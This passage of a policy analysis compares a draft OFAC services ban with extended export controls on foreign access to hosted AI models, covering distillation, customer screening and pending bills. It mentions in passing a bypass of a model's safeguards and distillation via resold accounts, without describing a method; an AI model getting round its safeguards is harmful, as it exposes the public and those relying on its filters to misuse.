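
Clause 3 resembles the definition of a "person of concern" in the U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill against distillation introduced in August. Like the clause, the bill starts with China and Russia, and it lets the Commerce Department add other countries under a US arms embargo. The bill covers only foreign persons, so it would not apply to an American student in Shanghai. The draft bars her, because a provider can check an internet address much more easily than a passport.

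OFAC's guidance on Russia illustrates clause 4. An American company may not sell accounting software to a reseller in another country if the reseller has indicated that it will supply a Russian company. Resellers of AI accounts rarely disclose such plans, so the BLADE Act targets the resellers themselves, calling them "fraudulent account network providers". The term covers foreigners who knowingly and intentionally sell or broker accounts that get a person of concern past a developer's location rules. It excludes anyone who only helps people in those countries reach the internet for free expression, which should protect most VPN companies.

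A large cloud platform that resells a covered model would usually be a US person with its own duty to check customers. The model's developer could reasonably rely on those checks unless it had information that contradicted them.

### What the general licenses would allow

The license for ordinary chat would let private individuals in China and Russia use a covered model with its safeguards on, up to perhaps 100 prompts a day. With that limit, Alibaba's distillation campaign against Claude would have needed about 30,000 accounts at its peak instead of 3,500. The limit would not stop a person who needs only one good answer, so the license's safety would depend on the model's filters. If somebody found a way around them, OFAC could suspend the chat license in a day and leave the other three in place. Providers could also decline to use the license, and Anthropic, which voluntarily refuses Chinese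 customers, probably would.

Defensive security is harder to define, because attackers look for the same flaws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a researcher who reviewed the findings behind the June order and thought the testers had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI". The license would therefore have to depend on who is asking and whose software they are examining. A hospital in Shanghai could scan its own network under a contract that names its staff. Chinese software makers are a greater risk, because Chinese rules require them to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours.

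A doctor asking about doses could rely on the chat license, but laboratory research needs more care. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) describes a flu vaccine researcher whose legitimate work produces sequences that resemble viral proteins. If a user who claimed to study mitochondrial genomes produced the same sequences, the mismatch would justify an investigation. Under a medical license, a hospital or university could vouch for the user and state the purpose, and use that didn't match that purpose could be investigated.

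Identity checks are riskiest for journalists. A reporter in Moscow may not want her passport scan in a company's files, and she probably hides her location already. A newsroom outside Russia could hold the account and vouch for her, but this would not help freelancers without one.

### Identity checks on AI customers

Banks must identify their customers, a practice called "know your customer", and several proposals would extend it to AI. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, distinguishes two versions: cloud companies checking the developers who rent their machines, and AI companies checking the people who use their models.

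Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made an early case for the first version in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), arguing that it could close gaps in the chip controls and warn the government of worrying developments. The Biden administration then proposed identity rules for American cloud providers but left office without finalizing them. Lawfare warned that such rules could raise concerns abroad about privacy, dependence on American technology companies and the reach of American law.

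*Know Your Scientist* has the most detailed plan for the second version, written for AI tools that design proteins. A researcher applies through her institution, which confirms her identity and takes responsibility for her. The company hosting the tool decides which institutions it trusts and refuses anyone on lists such as OFAC's sanctions list and the Commerce Department's Entity List. It then screens the tool's output and watches for patterns that do not fit the stated purpose. A person reviews each case before the company suspends anyone, and companies share the names of those they exclude.

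The plan would suit a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved organizations, but it fits a consumer chatbot much less well. Feldman and colleagues justify the friction on the grounds that few people without an institution need to design proteins, whereas almost everybody has lawful uses for a general language model.

The draft's checks are lighter for that reason. To qualify for leniency under clause 6, a provider would have to:

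- check the internet address behind every request, including requests made with API keys;
- compare customers' names with the sanctions lists, in the customers' own scripts, and repeat this whenever a list changes;
- obtain declarations of ownership from organizations, and verify them for large accounts;
- ask for identification from anyone whose use passes a set volume;
- test its location blocks from outside every month.

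Each item addresses a failure described in OFAC's settlements with software companies and cryptocurrency exchanges. Strict liability would still apply to a provider that skipped one. The drawback is that evaders could also use a published list to learn which checks they have to pass, so OFAC would need to revise it often.

### The same access under an extended export control

BIS could reach much the same users if Congress passed the House's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a location other than the item's. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious national security or foreign policy risk. BIS would then have to add capable models to the Commerce Control List, which has had no entry for them since November, and choose which countries the license requirement covers.

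Under this definition, it would no longer matter whether a chat "releases" a model. A German student in Boston who used a model in Virginia would have remote access to it, because she is a foreign person in a different place from the servers. BIS could still limit the license requirement to users in China and Russia. But the bill's definition covers foreign persons of any nationality, so a future order like the one in June would be easier to defend in court.

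The bill covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", but it is unclear whether this describes the provider's conduct or the user's. If it means the provider's, a company that took reasonable care would not be liable when a barred user deceived it, which is more lenient than OFAC's rule. If it means the user's, the provider gets very little protection, because people who enter prompts do so intentionally.

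The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) seems narrower than a services prohibition. According to PRIA's *Remote Access Security Act*, the bill would cover foreign actors who use cloud infrastructure to reach items on the Commerce Control List. That includes renting a server with H100s but probably not chatting with a finished model, so a services ban could be the only way to regulate hosted models even if Congress passes the bill. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*, shows the House version in the Senate Banking Committee.

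| | Draft services ban | Export control extended to remote access |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the provider must know | User's location, owners of corporate customers, whether a general license applies | Model's classification, user's location, end user and end use, and nationality if BIS asks for it |
| Liability | Strict, with leniency for listed checks | Possibly limited to negligence |
| Speed | New order for China, then a determination within days | New law and list entry, then a letter the same day |
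| Legal footing | IEEPA, with its exception for informational materials | ECRA, with no such exception and little court review |
| Public notice | Published before it takes effect | Published rule or private letter |
| Users in allied countries | Unaffected unless barred owners control their company | Depends on the countries BIS chooses |
| Foreign companies hosting American models | Covered mainly through the American supplier | Covered directly, because the item is American |
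| Foreign models and published weights | Not covered | Mostly not covered |

The House bill would also require Commerce to keep congressional committees informed about planned remote-access regulations, including their likely effect on the economy. Congress could not veto the regulations. The duty to inform applies only to regulations, so a private letter to one company might not trigger it.

Neither design stops a barred user from turning to a foreign model. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download the day after the June order. Sakana, a Japanese lab, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser see such launches as responses to Washington. A lab cannot train a model overnight, so the order can have affected only when the models launched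 and how they were advertised, but they were still available to customers.

### June 2026 under the draft

If OFAC had issued the draft in June in place of Commerce's letter, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could almost certainly have stayed online. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off every foreign national. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data. A test of location and ownership would not have required that data, because Anthropic already blocked addresses in China and Russia and refused companies with majority owners there. Legion LegalTech's programmers in Canada and Anthropic's foreign researchers in San Francisco would have kept working.

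The draft would not have addressed the government's stated concern, a bypass of Fable's safeguards, because Americans and VPN users could exploit the bypass as easily as anyone else. OFAC could have suspended the license for ordinary chat, but this would have cut off only people who were honest about being in China or Russia. A dangerous bypass calls for fixing it, withdrawing the model from everyone, or allowing access only for vetted organizations, which Commerce did for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

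Hoefer mentions another explanation for the order, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. This explanation comes from a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. A ban on Chinese users fits that concern better. But Mythos was open only to approved customers, so such a group had presumably posed as one or used one's account, and it would probably have gotten past a location check too.

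### Screening ten million accounts

Barred users are hard to identify because they are usually a small share of a large customer base. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to barred persons. If its screen flags 90 percent of the barred accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it will flag 9,000 barred accounts and 99,900 permitted ones.

The screen flags 9,000 barred accounts and misses 1,000. It also flags 99,900 lawful users, or 1 percent of the 9.99 million, so only about 8 percent of the flags are correct. Reviewing all 108,900 flagged accounts at ten minutes each would take nine people one year.

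| Variation | Barred accounts stopped | Barred accounts missed | Lawful users flagged or refused | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| False flags cut to 0.1 percent | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| Ten times as many barred accounts | 90,000 | 10,000 | 99,000 | 48% |
| Identity check after a flag | 8,100 | 1,900 | 4,995 | 62% |

The last row assumes that a tenth of the flagged barred users pass the identity check with false papers, and that 5 percent of the flagged lawful users fail it or refuse to take it. The check spares about 95,000 lawful users and lets 900 more barred users through. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a barred user can do with the model.

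The provider has a financial incentive to use a weak screen. If every account paid $20 a month, turning away 99,900 lawful customers would cost about $2 million a month. Under OFAC's formula, the base penalty for one month's payments from the 1,000 missed accounts would be $10,000 if the provider reported them, or $1 million if it did not. Heavy screening would be cheaper only if OFAC found the case "egregious," which would raise the base penalty to about $189 million even if the provider had reported the payments.

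Most of the 1,000 missed accounts would belong to people who hid their location, probably including the users the government cares about most.

### Arguments for a services rule

The fullest proposal for sanctions is Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. It would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. A new IEEPA order would then stop American cloud companies from supplying them with computing for AI training, and would freeze the assets of people who ran the distillation campaigns or sold the accounts. Treasury would block the labs completely only if they continued. Unlike existing sanctions, this approach would let the President restrict one service without cutting off all dealings, and lift each measure when the labs changed their conduct.

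Congress is considering harsher versions. Under the BLADE Act, Commerce would have 180 days to identify distillers and account sellers, and the President would have to block them unless he certified that a waiver was in the national interest. A similar House bill, which the Foreign Affairs Committee approved 43–0, would let the President decide whether to block them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that discretion is better, because a President who must impose sanctions cannot offer to withhold them.

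The BLADE Act's definitions are also very wide, covering any foreigner, in any country, who trains a model on another model's answers in breach of that model's terms of service. A Danish doctoral student who did this could in theory have her assets frozen. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill but wants changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

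The strongest argument against sanctioning named companies is that the benefits of distillation spread to others. Other Chinese labs pick up the same abilities from published methods and downloadable weights without sending a prompt to an American model. Listed companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks. A ban on a whole country, like the draft, does not depend on names, but it bars many harmless users and gives Beijing more reason to retaliate, most likely by restricting critical minerals.

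### Arguments for extending export controls

The Senate sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act say that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025). FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) calls this a dangerous loophole because foreign adversaries can rent chips remotely, and the same reasoning applies to a hosted model whose weights they are not allowed to have. BIS could also review customers individually and approve the safe ones, and its controls would still apply to an American model hosted on a Japanese company's servers.

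The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where there is something physical to inspect, which an AI service lacks, and that an American can always pass the service's answers to a foreigner. The first objection is overstated, because a provider can monitor how a customer uses a model and cut off her access, which no chip seller can do. The second is sound, and it applies equally to a services ban.

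The stronger objection is to sorting users by nationality, which BIS's categories encourage. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises businesses to trace every internal tool, automated agent and outside platform that could give a foreign employee access to a restricted model. A bank with staff from 60 countries might find it cheaper to stop using the model.

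### Arguments against access bans, and for licensing models

Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home. They argue that the chip controls pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away, and that sudden bans on models lead other countries to avoid depending on American ones. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed while the chip controls were in force, but smuggling, rented chips and distillation may explain part of that, so it is weak evidence that denying access backfires. Supporters of bans can also reply that an eight-month delay is worthwhile if defenders use it to fix their software.

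Others would have the government judge the model before release. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, proposes mandatory testing of the most powerful models, either by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or by private auditors that the government licenses. He wants Congress to give the center at least $100 million a year, up from $15 million now. Rozenshtein also concludes that Congress must write a proper process if the government intends to switch models on and off.

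Licensing fits the June case better than any rule about foreigners, because a flaw that any user can exploit is a reason to withhold a model from everyone. Sexton admits that agencies can be slow, a White House could misuse the power, and auditors paid by the labs might approve whatever they see. Testing before release can also miss flaws. Anthropic had given the government an early look at its model, according to HSF Kramer, but the bypass became known only after the launch.

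Licensing a model also doesn't determine who may use it. A model safe enough for the American public could still help a hostile army translate intercepted messages or plan its supplies. To prevent that, the government would need a services ban or an export control in addition to the license.
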